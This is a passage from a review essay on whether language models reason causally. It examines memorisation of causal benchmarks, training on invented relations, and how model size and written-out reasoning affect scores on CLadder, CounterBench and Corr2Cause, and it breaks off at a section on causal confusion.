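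One of the datasets, from Tübingen, consists of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised it by giving them the beginning of a row and asking for the rest. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 filled in 58% of the missing cells correctly and reproduced 19% of rows without an error, while GPT-4 filled in 61% of the cells and reproduced 25% of the rows.

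The survey concludes that memorisation has only a marginal influence on the models' causal performance, but the recall rates do not show that. Measuring the influence would require comparing a model's accuracy on the pairs it can reproduce with its accuracy on those it can't. Even a model that had never seen the dataset could answer from memorised facts, since many books and web pages explain, for example, that temperature falls with altitude.

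Zečević and colleagues criticise the dataset. Its compilers do not guarantee that every pair has the right label, and some labels are educated guesses. A model that reasons correctly therefore loses a point wherever the label is wrong, whereas a model that has memorised the labels does not. They also use pair 85 to argue that a high score is meaningless, but this example is less convincing. It pairs the week in which someone measured a cow's milk with the milk's protein content. Protein content can't affect the week, so anyone who understands the two names can give the direction, whether or not they have read about milk.

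Kıcıman's co-author Amit Sharma later helped to show how widespread memorised tests are. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave language models such as GPT-4 the name of a well-known benchmark and a list of its variables, but none of its arrows. The models supplied every arrow correctly for three small textbook graphs, Asia, Cancer and Earthquake. They scored much lower on larger graphs, with an F1 of 0.44 for Child and 0.36 for one about car insurance.

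The Earthquake graph shows how much recall depends on the prompt. It describes a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and two neighbours, John and Mary, who may phone when they hear it. When Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 about pairs of these variables without naming the benchmark, it reasonably replied that it had no information about John or Mary. A model may therefore have memorised a graph even if it fails to produce it under one prompt.

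### Counting facts in the training text

The first step of the proof requires knowing which causal facts the training text contains. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models, but Feng and colleagues used two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose developers had published the text. They searched OLMo's corpus for exact statements and found "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the two corpora, correct causal statements were on average about twelve times as common as incorrect ones.

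OLMo was more accurate about relations that its training text stated more often. When Feng and colleagues grouped relations by frequency, the rank correlation between frequency and F1 was 0.9 on one of the main tests. This correlation doesn't show that repetition causes accuracy, because common facts may also be easier to infer from everything else a model has read. To test whether it does, they invented 100 causal relations between things that do not exist, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with every increase. When they also inserted reversed or negated versions, the model's confidence in the original statement tended to fall.

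This is good evidence that language models recite causal facts and that repetition helps them do so. It does not show that they can only recite, since recitation is the only way to be right about a blaonge. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no benefit for causal reasoning when a text had appeared in The Pile, an open training corpus, and cites earlier work suggesting that reliable memorisation takes a hundred or more repetitions. The study could not determine whether the models had never learned the causal patterns or had learned them and failed to use them.

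Another experiment by Feng and colleagues is harder to explain as simple recitation. They put a causal question after a short scenario that made the relation more or less plausible. For example, rain causes flooding during a monsoon in a city with poor drains, but not during a drizzle in a city with good drains. For one set of relations, GPT-4o agreed that the cause produces the effect 87% of the time with no scenario, 96% after a favourable one and 35% after an unfavourable one. A model that only repeated the most common sentence would have agreed every time. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios itself, but human annotators largely agreed with its judgement of them.

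### Questions newer than the training data

If a model only repeats answers it has read, it should do badly on events that took place after its training data ends. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They distinguish "level-1" causal reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the prompt, from "level-2" reasoning, which can derive new causal knowledge. They hypothesize that language models are capable of only level-1 reasoning.

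The researchers downloaded articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* had published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. These were newer than the training data of the four models they tested, which ended between September 2021 and August 2023. GPT-3.5 then wrote multiple-choice questions about the causes and effects in each article. For an easy version, it imitated an existing set of questions. For a hard version, it summarised the article, extracted the causal pairs and made up false pairs as wrong options. Each question came with a short background passage. The table compares the results with those on three earlier benchmarks.

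| Benchmark | Source of the text | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe 2024, easy | news, 2024 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe 2024, hard | news, 2024 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

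Chi and colleagues attribute the drop on the new questions mainly to the freshness of the text, because news is close to everyday life and uses few technical terms. Their figures suggest that how the questions are written may also matter. The easy and hard versions come from the same articles, so they are equally fresh, yet every model scores 5 to 7 percentage points lower on the hard one. That difference is almost as large as the 6 to 10 point drop from e-CARE to the easy version. Scores also don't fall steadily as the text gets newer, since three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

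A cleaner design would use the same procedure to write questions from news published before the training cut-off, then compare the two sets. The answer key may also be unreliable because GPT-3.5 wrote it, and every mistake lowers the score of a model that reasons correctly.

Besides relying on publication dates, Chi and colleagues tried to confirm that the text was new with a statistical test, which measures the probability a model assigns to each benchmark's least likely words. They took high probability as a sign that text was new, and the news questions scored highest. But a model normally assigns higher probability to text it has seen, so the result, if it indicates anything, suggests that the news questions were less new to the model than the other benchmarks. The publication dates are better evidence that the text was new.

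The paper also offers a theoretical reason for its hypothesis. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the order of words in a sentence need not match the order of cause and effect. This is true, but it does not limit what a model can learn. People also produce words one at a time, and they can still reason about causes. "The storm came because the pressure had dropped" mentions the effect first, but to predict the end of the sentence well, a model must in some way connect storms with pressure.

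The scores on fresh news are lower than those on COPA, but they are hard to explain by recitation alone. Claude 3 Opus got three quarters of the easy questions right about events it could not have read about. It may have found some answers in the background passages, which improved the scores significantly. In a third version, where a question could have up to four correct options, GPT-3.5 and Claude mostly failed by leaving out true causes and seldom chose false ones.

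Srivastava and colleagues applied the same idea to science, using four causal graphs that experts had drawn up and published after the models' training data ended. One covers Alzheimer's disease, two cover the course of COVID-19, and one covers Swedish bus delays. Scores for these graphs were mostly close to zero on the memorisation tests that had shown the models had memorised the textbook graphs.

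| Graph | Language model alone | Best statistical method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory (11 variables) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's (11 variables) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Swedish buses (11 variables) | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications (63 variables) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The same language-model method scores 0.93 on the textbook Asia graph, so results on old benchmarks greatly overstate how well it does on new research. The method was still useful on the respiratory graph, where nine out of ten arrows it drew were correct, although it found fewer than half of the true ones. Some of the shortfall comes from the Alzheimer's reference graph itself, because the five experts behind it disagreed substantially and the published version keeps any arrow that two of them accepted.

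A new graph may also contain only known facts. Doctors knew a good deal about how damaged lungs lower blood oxygen before COVID-19, and a model could reproduce such facts one arrow at a time to form a graph that nobody had published. The combined method starts with the language model's arrows and uses a statistical algorithm to add others from data. Its higher scores suggest that the two sources provide different information.

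*DMCD* (2026), which also combines a language model with statistics, reports a more direct check for memorised graphs. When the researchers prompted the language model to continue benchmark material, it produced plausible but incorrect continuations. They also removed the variable descriptions from a benchmark called the Tennessee Eastman Process, reasoning that a memorised graph would survive this. They conclude from the result that the method interprets the descriptions rather than recalling the graph. This rules out recitation of the graph, but the model may still recite general facts about pumps and valves once it knows that a variable is a valve.

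### Counterfactuals that no text contained

It is almost impossible to be sure that a model trained on natural text has never read something. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, avoided the problem by inventing both the language and the systems it describes. They accept the causal hierarchy theorem but, like Lampinen and colleagues, point out that ordinary language reports interventions. Their example is Alice, who drinks from a bottle in Wonderland and finds herself ten inches high.

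Each of their systems has four variables, V₁ to V₄. A variable equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the variables before it plus a little random noise:

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ, summed over all i < j.

Each system has four constants and six weights, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different systems. Every system has a name of four arbitrary letters.

The training text contains two kinds of line. A data line gives a system's name, up to two interventions, and the resulting noisy values of the variables. An inference line gives the name, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual average and spread for each variable. For example, suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is noise, and we observe that V₁ was 2.0 and V₂ was 2.1. Then U₂ was 0.1, so if V₁ had been −1.0, V₂ would have been −0.9. An inference line gives such results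 without the steps.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer network of the same general type as GPT to predict the next token, passing through about 1.2 million lines 300 times. For 1,000 systems chosen at random, the network saw only data lines, which gave it noisy records of experiments on those systems but none of their equations or graphs and no counterfactuals about them. After training, the researchers asked the network 10,000 counterfactual questions.

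| | Systems with both kinds of line | Systems with data lines only |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the network | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Average error when always giving the mean answer | 2.340 | 2.237 |

The network writes numbers to one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 is well below the smallest difference it can express. It did as well on the 1,000 held-out systems as on the others, and it cannot have memorised the held-out answers because they were not in the text.

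The researchers then trained simple decoders to read a system's constants and weights from the network's internal activity just after the four letters of the system's name. They tested the decoders on 1,000 systems not used in the decoders' training. In the first layers, the decoders did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. At the best layer for each number, accuracy ranged from 50% for the constant of V₄ to 100% for the constant of V₁. The network had turned an arbitrary name into a partly readable description of the system's mechanism. However, all the systems in this analysis had both kinds of line, so it does not show how the network represented the separate set of 1,000 held-out systems.

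A decoder can pick up information that a network never uses. To test whether this network used the decoded information, Butkus and Kriegeskorte altered its internal activity until the decoder read the weight from V₁ to V₂ as 1 instead of 0. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense on the network itself. The network's answers changed to those that would be correct for a system with the new weight. However, the paper illustrates this with a single query, and the edit was in the third layer, where the decoder identified that weight correctly only 40% of the time. The evidence that the network uses its internal model is therefore weaker than the evidence that it generalises.

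This does not contradict the theorem, because the data lines record interventions and the systems all belong to a narrow family in which such data determine every counterfactual. The network had to learn what the systems in this family have in common, and how to compute counterfactuals for them, from the other 58,049 systems. Real text is less orderly, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte describe their setting as a toy.

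### Telling recitation from reasoning

In an appendix, Zečević and colleagues ask how far understanding causality differs from knowing about it. They compare the question to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. If knowing were enough, they write, foundation models would count as causal, and an observer who saw only the output could not tell the difference. They add that the question is unresolved for human thought too.

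A single answer can't show whether a model is reasoning or reciting. A model could say "Open surgery is better for kidney stones, once you allow for the size of the stone" because it remembers this from a textbook or because it worked it out from the table. Answers to several questions are more informative. If the labels "open surgery" and "puncture" are swapped in the table but the numbers stay the same, the correct answer becomes the puncture. A model that calculates will recommend the puncture, while one that recites will still recommend open surgery. Invented words, altered figures and longer chains also change the right answer or remove the familiar cue while leaving the method the same.

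Errors are harder to interpret, because a model that fails such a test may have been reciting, or it may have reasoned and made a mistake, as GPT-3 perhaps did with causal chains before it saw worked examples. A rule that gives correct answers for new letters, numbers and systems is a procedure for reasoning, although a defender of the conjecture can still say that the model recited the rule instead of a fact. Behaviour can show how far a model's answers extend beyond the cases in its training text, and this can differ between topics within the same model.

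The verbal version of the conjecture rules out a learned procedure, because it requires every correct answer to be a fact from the training data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network is a counterexample to that version as a general law of next-token prediction, though the network is not a language model and shows only what such training can produce. The symbolic version rules out very little, and the network fits it, because the network answered correctly as a result of training that reduced its prediction error. The symbolic version is therefore compatible with the experiment, but it does not support the paper's claim that language models "cannot be causal".

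In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Pietsch (2026) argues that training implements an old form of induction, the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill among others recommended. One compares two situations that differ in a single circumstance and sees whether the outcome changes. For a language model, the circumstances are the words so far and the outcome is the next word. If there is enough training text, it contains many passages that are alike except for one word, and the model learns from them which words make a difference to what follows. In Pietsch's view, this goes beyond recombining what a model has read and fundamentally parallels the experimental method.

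The parallel is imperfect because an experimenter changes one circumstance and holds the rest fixed, whereas a training program must use passages as people wrote them. Two passages that differ in one word may also come from writers who differ in what they know or want, which confounds the comparison. The method's results are also true of the world only if the writers were right, as Pietsch partly grants when he asks for adequately chosen training text.

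The invented relations of Feng and colleagues suggest a way to test the conjecture on a real language model. Someone could train a model on some documents that say "blaonges cause golonekes" and others that say golonekes cause a third invented thing, with no document containing both claims, and then ask whether blaonges cause the third thing. No document would state the answer, so a model that could only recite would have to guess. The facts needed to derive the answer would be in the model's parameters, not in the prompt.

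## Do larger models answer intervention and counterfactual questions better?

Some benchmark questions about interventions supply the causal graph and the probabilities, so the model only has to calculate the answer. Others give a story or a list of correlations, and the model must work out what causes what. The causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent a model from answering the first kind, because those questions include the causal assumptions that data alone lack.

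The best-known benchmark, CLadder, mostly tests calculation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), CLadder and similar tests measure how accurately a model carries out an inference when the problem states everything it needs. Zhijing Jin and others released CLadder in 2023. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each item combines a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the item into English. The version in *CRAwDAD* (2025) has 10,112 questions: 3,160 on association, 3,160 on intervention and 3,792 on counterfactuals.

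### A question about fertiliser

The following invented problem has the form of a CLadder item. Soil quality affects whether a farmer uses a fertiliser and whether the harvest is good. The fertiliser also affects the harvest, and no other factors are involved. On poor soil, 30% of unfertilised fields and 50% of fertilised fields have a good harvest. On good soil, the figures are 80% and 70%. 40% of the fields have good soil, and farmers fertilise 80% of the poor fields but only 20% of the good ones.

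Out of 1,000 fields, farmers fertilise 480 poor ones and 80 good ones, and leave 120 poor ones and 320 good ones unfertilised. We can ask a question about these fields on each rung of the causal ladder.

- *Association: are good harvests more common on fertilised fields?* The fertilised fields have 240 + 56 = 296 good harvests out of 560, or 52.9%. The others have 36 + 256 = 292 out of 440, or 66.4%. The answer is no.
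- *Intervention: would fertilising every field produce more good harvests than fertilising none?* With fertiliser everywhere there are 300 + 280 = 580 good harvests, and with none there are 180 + 320 = 500. The answer is yes.
- *Counterfactual: would the fields that farmers fertilised have done worse without it?* Those 560 fields had 296 good harvests. Unfertilised, they would have had 144 + 64 = 208, or 37.1%. The answer is yes, and the effect on these fields (15.7 percentage points) is about twice the effect on all fields (8 points), because farmers mostly fertilised the poor soil that benefits.

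Knowing that soil is the only confounder lets us compute all three answers. A model that gave the first answer to the second question would be using an association to answer a question about an intervention, an error that *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) calls rung collapse. The more capable models made this error less often on CLadder and a second benchmark.

### CLadder rung by rung

CLadder's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing scores 50%. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* reports that GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0% in the original CLadder study.

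Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They used CLadder's own program to generate 9,866 new questions of ten types and gave them to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested some of the models both with and without written-out reasoning. The averages below combine their results by rung, but Clarke and colleagues group three of the question types differently. For example, they count the effect of a treatment on those who received it as an intervention question, although it concerns what would have happened to cases that turned out otherwise, like the third fertiliser question.

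| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 45.1% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 59.3% | 83.3% | 60.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.6% | 68.5% | 56.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 | 66.3% | 86.8% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5, direct answer | 83.6% | 85.6% | 78.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.2% | 94.7% |
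| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct answer | 84.4% | 91.1% | 81.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 96.8% | 91.4% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Newer models do much better on every rung, but we can't tell from the table whether size is the reason. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed its data and training methods as well as the amount of computation. The two OLMo models, whose sizes are public, are a better comparison, though they also come from slightly different releases. The larger one has more than four times as many parameters and scored 14 points higher on association, 2 points higher on intervention and 7 points higher on counterfactuals.

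Written-out reasoning has a clearer effect, because each comparison is within one model. It raised GPT-5.5's total score by 13 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 9. The gains varied across the ten question types. GPT-5.6 Sol improved most on correlation questions, from 65.6% to 93.2%, and GPT-5.5 improved most on questions about the bias from selecting cases by a common effect, from 56.9% to 94.5%.

Higher rungs are not always harder for language models. The older models did worst on association, the lowest rung, and best on intervention. They did best on intervention because most of those questions ask for an average effect, on which GPT-4 already scored 98.5%.

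The gap between intervention and counterfactual questions shrank from 18 points for GPT-4 to 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol answering directly, and it vanished when GPT-5.6 Sol used reasoning. But GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on average effects, so any progress on counterfactuals was bound to narrow the gap. The gap vanished with reasoning only because GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of one type of intervention question wrong, those about selecting by a common effect. Without that type, the gap would be about 7 points. Association questions were slightly harder than counterfactual ones for GPT-4 but about 5 points easier for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. Accuracy has risen toward the maximum on all three rungs, but the gaps between them show no steady narrowing that could be attributed to scale.

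### Patterns in the questions

Clarke and colleagues do not think the high scores reflect any causal reasoning. A program wrote the questions, and patterns in them reveal many of the answers. A model can answer a typical question about an average effect by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the wording is "increase" or "decrease". In the fertiliser problem, too, comparing the first two percentages, 30 and 50, gives the right answer about the intervention without using the soil or the graph.

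To measure how well such cues alone predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs were features such as the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained certain words. The classifier scored 87%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did when answering directly.

Removing the background and the causal graph from the questions lowered five frontier models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance without the probabilities needed to calculate the answer. Some models were sensitive to irrelevant words. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never when "hard-working" was changed to "working".

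CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that current models have probably learned their patterns in training. They cite a 2025 study by Maasch and colleagues in which OpenAI's o4-mini, unprompted, produced text in CLadder's style. Generating new questions with the same program does not solve this problem, because they follow the same patterns.

The experiments establish that a model can score well on CLadder without calculating anything causal, but it is less certain that the language models actually do this. Their above-chance answers without the numbers could also come from guessing about familiar subjects, which requires no exposure to the benchmark. The shortcuts also fail on one of the ten question types, deterministic counterfactuals, which give exact rules, as in Pearl's story of the two riflemen, and ask what would have happened had one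 fact been different. The random forest scored 48.6% on these questions, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% when it answered directly and 94.0% with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved almost as much. A language model may notice cues that the forest's features miss, but a gain of more than 20 points from writing out the steps is what we would expect if the steps helped the model work out the answer.

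The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.6 Sol. No CLadder scores seem to exist for the generation after it.

### CounterBench and the value of writing out steps

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 questions, each with five to nine events. The events have made-up names, which are meant to keep models from guessing based on familiar subjects. Half of the correct answers are "yes".

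In one question, Nuv causes Druk. Plog occurs when Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which leads through Yurd to Wrox. The task is to say whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and causes Skrim, which leads through Zimb and Yurd to Wrox. In a faulty answer that Chen and colleagues print, a model wrote an arrow from Druk to Plog but left out the "not", and so concluded that Wrox would not occur.

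The questions are less counterfactual than their name suggests. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reserves the word "intervention" for future changes. A true counterfactual normally also requires abduction, but the question about Wrox involves no chance and no background factor to infer, so its answer is the same as for an intervention that prevents Nuv. Another of the five question types does add an observed fact.

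Chen and colleagues compared four ways of answering. In the first, the model answers without special instructions. CausalCoT, a method from the original CLadder study, prompts the model to extract the graph, classify the question and derive a formula. In the solver method, the model passes the problem to external causal-inference software. CoIn, their own method, gives the model worked examples and guides it through abduction, action and prediction, with a check at the end.

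| Model | No special instructions | Solver | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 51.9% | 50.1% | 49.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 51.4% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4% | 50.3% | 64.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 52.8% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 49.3% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

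Without instructions, GPT-4o did hardly better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and both were close to chance. With CoIn, both improved greatly, and GPT-4o scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o mini. None of the methods improved GPT-3's performance. Written-out steps therefore account for most of the improvement, but only in models able to follow them, and larger models follow them better. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

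The external software did not help. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild it from a published description because the original code was unavailable, and the language model still had to extract the graph correctly before the software could use it. Their result is weak evidence about how well a current model would do if it wrote and ran its own program. A few lines of code containing the rules could answer any CounterBench question, but there seems to be no published test of 2026 models writing and running such code on CounterBench or CLadder.

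Clarke and colleagues ran newer models on CounterBench with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. All scored close to 50%, including GPT-5.5 (50.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (52.1%) with reasoning switched on. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over.

That result is hard to interpret. GPT-4o answered nine out of ten of the same questions correctly once it wrote out its steps, so a reasoning model released two years later should be able to trace a chain of nine events. Several models in the original study gave the same answer to every question, which scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, and we cannot tell from the accuracies alone whether that happened here.

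The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and four open models that Clarke and colleagues had fine-tuned on CLadder scored between 59% and 72%. The wording of CounterBench evidently reveals some answers too. If the commercial models had learned CLadder's patterns as the forest and the fine-tuned models did, they should also have done better than chance on CounterBench, but they did not. Clarke and colleagues accept that the commercial models are not relying on the same combination of features. Testing current models with a CoIn-style prompt would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

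Maasch and colleagues tested a related skill, combining causal quantities for parts of a system into an answer about the whole. Clarke and colleagues report that only OpenAI's o1 maintained its performance in this test as the problems became more complex. Since o1 was a reasoning model, this fits the pattern in CounterBench, although a single model is weak evidence.

### From correlations to causes

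*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the Corr2Cause benchmark. The model receives a description of which variables in a small system are correlated and which are independent, but not the causal graph. It has to decide whether a given causal hypothesis follows from that description.

If A and B are each correlated with C but independent of one another, only one graph fits, A → C ← B, so the hypothesis "A directly causes C" is valid. If all three are correlated, but A and C become independent once B is known, three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. "A directly causes B" is true in only one of them, so that hypothesis is invalid.

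The theorem does not make this task impossible either. Each question specifies a closed system, which rules out hidden confounders, and Jin and colleagues also assume faithfulness, which means that no two influences cancel exactly. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations. To score well, a model must therefore identify the cases where the correlations don't determine whether the hypothesis is true.

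Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables and sorted them into 2,376 groups whose members imply the same independences. From these they produced 207,972 questions and set aside 1,162 of them for testing. About 15% of the test hypotheses are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. They used F1 instead of accuracy because such a model scores 0 on it.

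None of the seventeen models did well. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 29.1, hardly more than the 26.4 from labeling every hypothesis valid. BART, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had the best score, 33.4. Within the GPT-3 family, larger versions were not visibly better at telling valid hypotheses from invalid ones. The smallest labeled nothing valid and scored 0, while the three larger ones labeled nearly everything valid and scored between 26 and 28.

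Further training on Corr2Cause questions raised the best F1 to 94.7, but that model's score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the hypotheses, and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet in the variable names, so that A became Z and B became Y. The models had learned the surface form of the questions more than the rules of inference.

Reasoning models produced different results. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini a prompt that set out the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent, with or without other variables held fixed. Next it finds the places where two arrows must meet, as at C in the first example, and then directs whatever other arrows it can. Finally, the model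 checks the hypothesis against every graph that remains. A second version used a separate prompt for each of these four steps.

| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full model | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

With four prompts, 91% of the hypotheses that o3-mini accepted were valid, and it found 78% of the valid ones. The full DeepSeek-R1, which is several times larger than the 70-billion-parameter version, scored about 15 points higher with either one prompt or four, so size mattered among reasoning models. Splitting the task into four prompts mattered just as much, because the smaller DeepSeek-R1 with four prompts matched the full model with one.

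A small program passed results between steps but did none of the causal inference, so the gain did not come from code tools. The instructions explain part of it, however. The researchers told the models which algorithm to run, whereas Jin and colleagues had mostly asked for an answer directly. The rise from 29 to 84 therefore shows that a model can carry out a method of causal discovery when given one, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model would choose that method unaided. These appear to be the best published results without further training on the benchmark, and there appear to be none for a model released in 2026.

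### Inferring causes from what a model has learned

All these tests put the relevant facts in the prompt. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) instead put the facts into the model's parameters and tested what it could infer from them. They used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, which makes their study the clearest comparison of sizes within one model family.

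They invented 100 events, called event1 to event100, and generated a causal graph that linked some of them. They then used the graph to produce short texts about the events, without ever stating which events caused which. Some texts gave the order of events ("event3 preceded event7"), and some said whether two events happened in the same place. Others contained counterfactuals, either positive (if event3 had not happened, event7 would not have happened) or negative (if event3 had not happened, event7 would still have happened).

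Each set had 40,000 texts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 36,000 of them and used the rest for validation. They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to competing causal statements. For a positive counterfactual, the options were that event3 causes event7, that event7 causes event3, and that neither causes the other, so chance accuracy was 33.3%. A negative counterfactual had two options, so chance accuracy was 50%.

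| What the texts described | Correct inference | Llama 2 7B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event came before another | The later did not cause the earlier | 76.9% | 50% |
| Events in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Negative counterfactuals | The first did not cause the second | 53.5% | 50% |
| Positive counterfactuals | The first caused the second | 28.7% | 33.3% |

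Size helped Llama 2 infer that a cause was absent, and the larger models did better than chance on these negative counterfactuals. It did not help them infer that a cause was present, and even the version with 70 billion parameters did no better than guessing on these positive counterfactuals. The larger models may have been more likely to deny a causal link, which would raise their score on negative counterfactuals even if they understood counterfactuals no better.

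All three versions also tended to infer from one event preceding another that the first caused the second, a fallacy known as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, and the larger versions did so more often. Joshi and colleagues reduced this error by adding explicit statements that some earlier events had not caused later ones.

The models failed in an even simpler way in an earlier version of the experiment, where the texts always mentioned the cause first. The model with 7 billion parameters chose the right causal statement 93% of the time when the statement also put the cause first, but only 2% of the time when it put the effect first ("event7 is caused by event3"). It had learned which name comes first, as had the larger versions, but mixing the order in as little as a tenth of the texts greatly reduced the problem.

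These results are evidence against the idea that adding parameters is enough for a model to derive new causal knowledge from what it has read. The evidence is limited, because the models span only a tenfold range of sizes, which is narrow for research on scaling laws, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Joshi and colleagues also measured the models' probabilities directly, so the models had no chance to recall the counterfactual and reason from it in writing. Even a person told that event7 would not have happened without event3 has to think briefly to infer the cause. Repeating the experiment with a reasoning model would distinguish a failure to store the fact from a failure to use it, but no one seems to have published such a test on current models.

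### Counterfactuals in name only

In some benchmarks, "counterfactual" means any departure from the familiar. The survey table in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) lists 6,000 arithmetic problems in unusual number bases alongside tests about causal systems. In base nine, for example, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units. A model that answers 62 has fallen back on base ten. Such problems are a useful test of whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule, but they involve no cause, no event that might have gone differently and no background factor to infer.

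*KOR-Bench* (2024) uses "counterfactual" in a similar sense. Its 250 counterfactual questions describe invented worlds, and the model has to answer by the rules of those worlds even where they contradict real life. Progress on such questions may help with CLadder or CounterBench, where a model also has to set aside facts it learned in training, but it is not progress on Pearl's third rung.

Causal tests from 2026 have moved away from yes-or-no puzzles. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) asks models about causes and effects in images. Models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were fairly reliable at identifying causal structure shown in an image, but less reliable at using it to predict consequences outside the image or the outcome of a change.

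*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to describe how events would have unfolded from an altered starting point, and scores their free-form answers on how coherent the causal structure is and how much of a full answer they cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six frontier models with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. Such questions are closer to what a historian or a policy adviser means by "what if", because the model has to supply the causal structure as well as follow it. They are also harder to mark, because there are no equations for computing the right answer. Each model comes from a different developer, so the ranking does not separate the effect of size from that of training.

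## What happens when a model trained to predict has to act?

A model that runs a shop's advertising or edits a company's software has to rely on what it learned in training, whereas a benchmark question supplies its facts in the prompt. The model's actions also change the situation it is predicting, while a wrong benchmark answer changes nothing outside the test. In 2022, some AI safety researchers argued that a model trained to predict a fixed body of data comes to rely on correlations that fail once it starts to act, and that scaling up data and parameters would not remove this reliance. Relying on a correlation that fails when someone acts or conditions change is called causal confusion.

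### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Their example is a person who tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. The data record the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. Suppose this person buys ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days, whatever they are wearing. If 80% of their shorts-wearing is on sunny days, the best prediction for a day with shorts is

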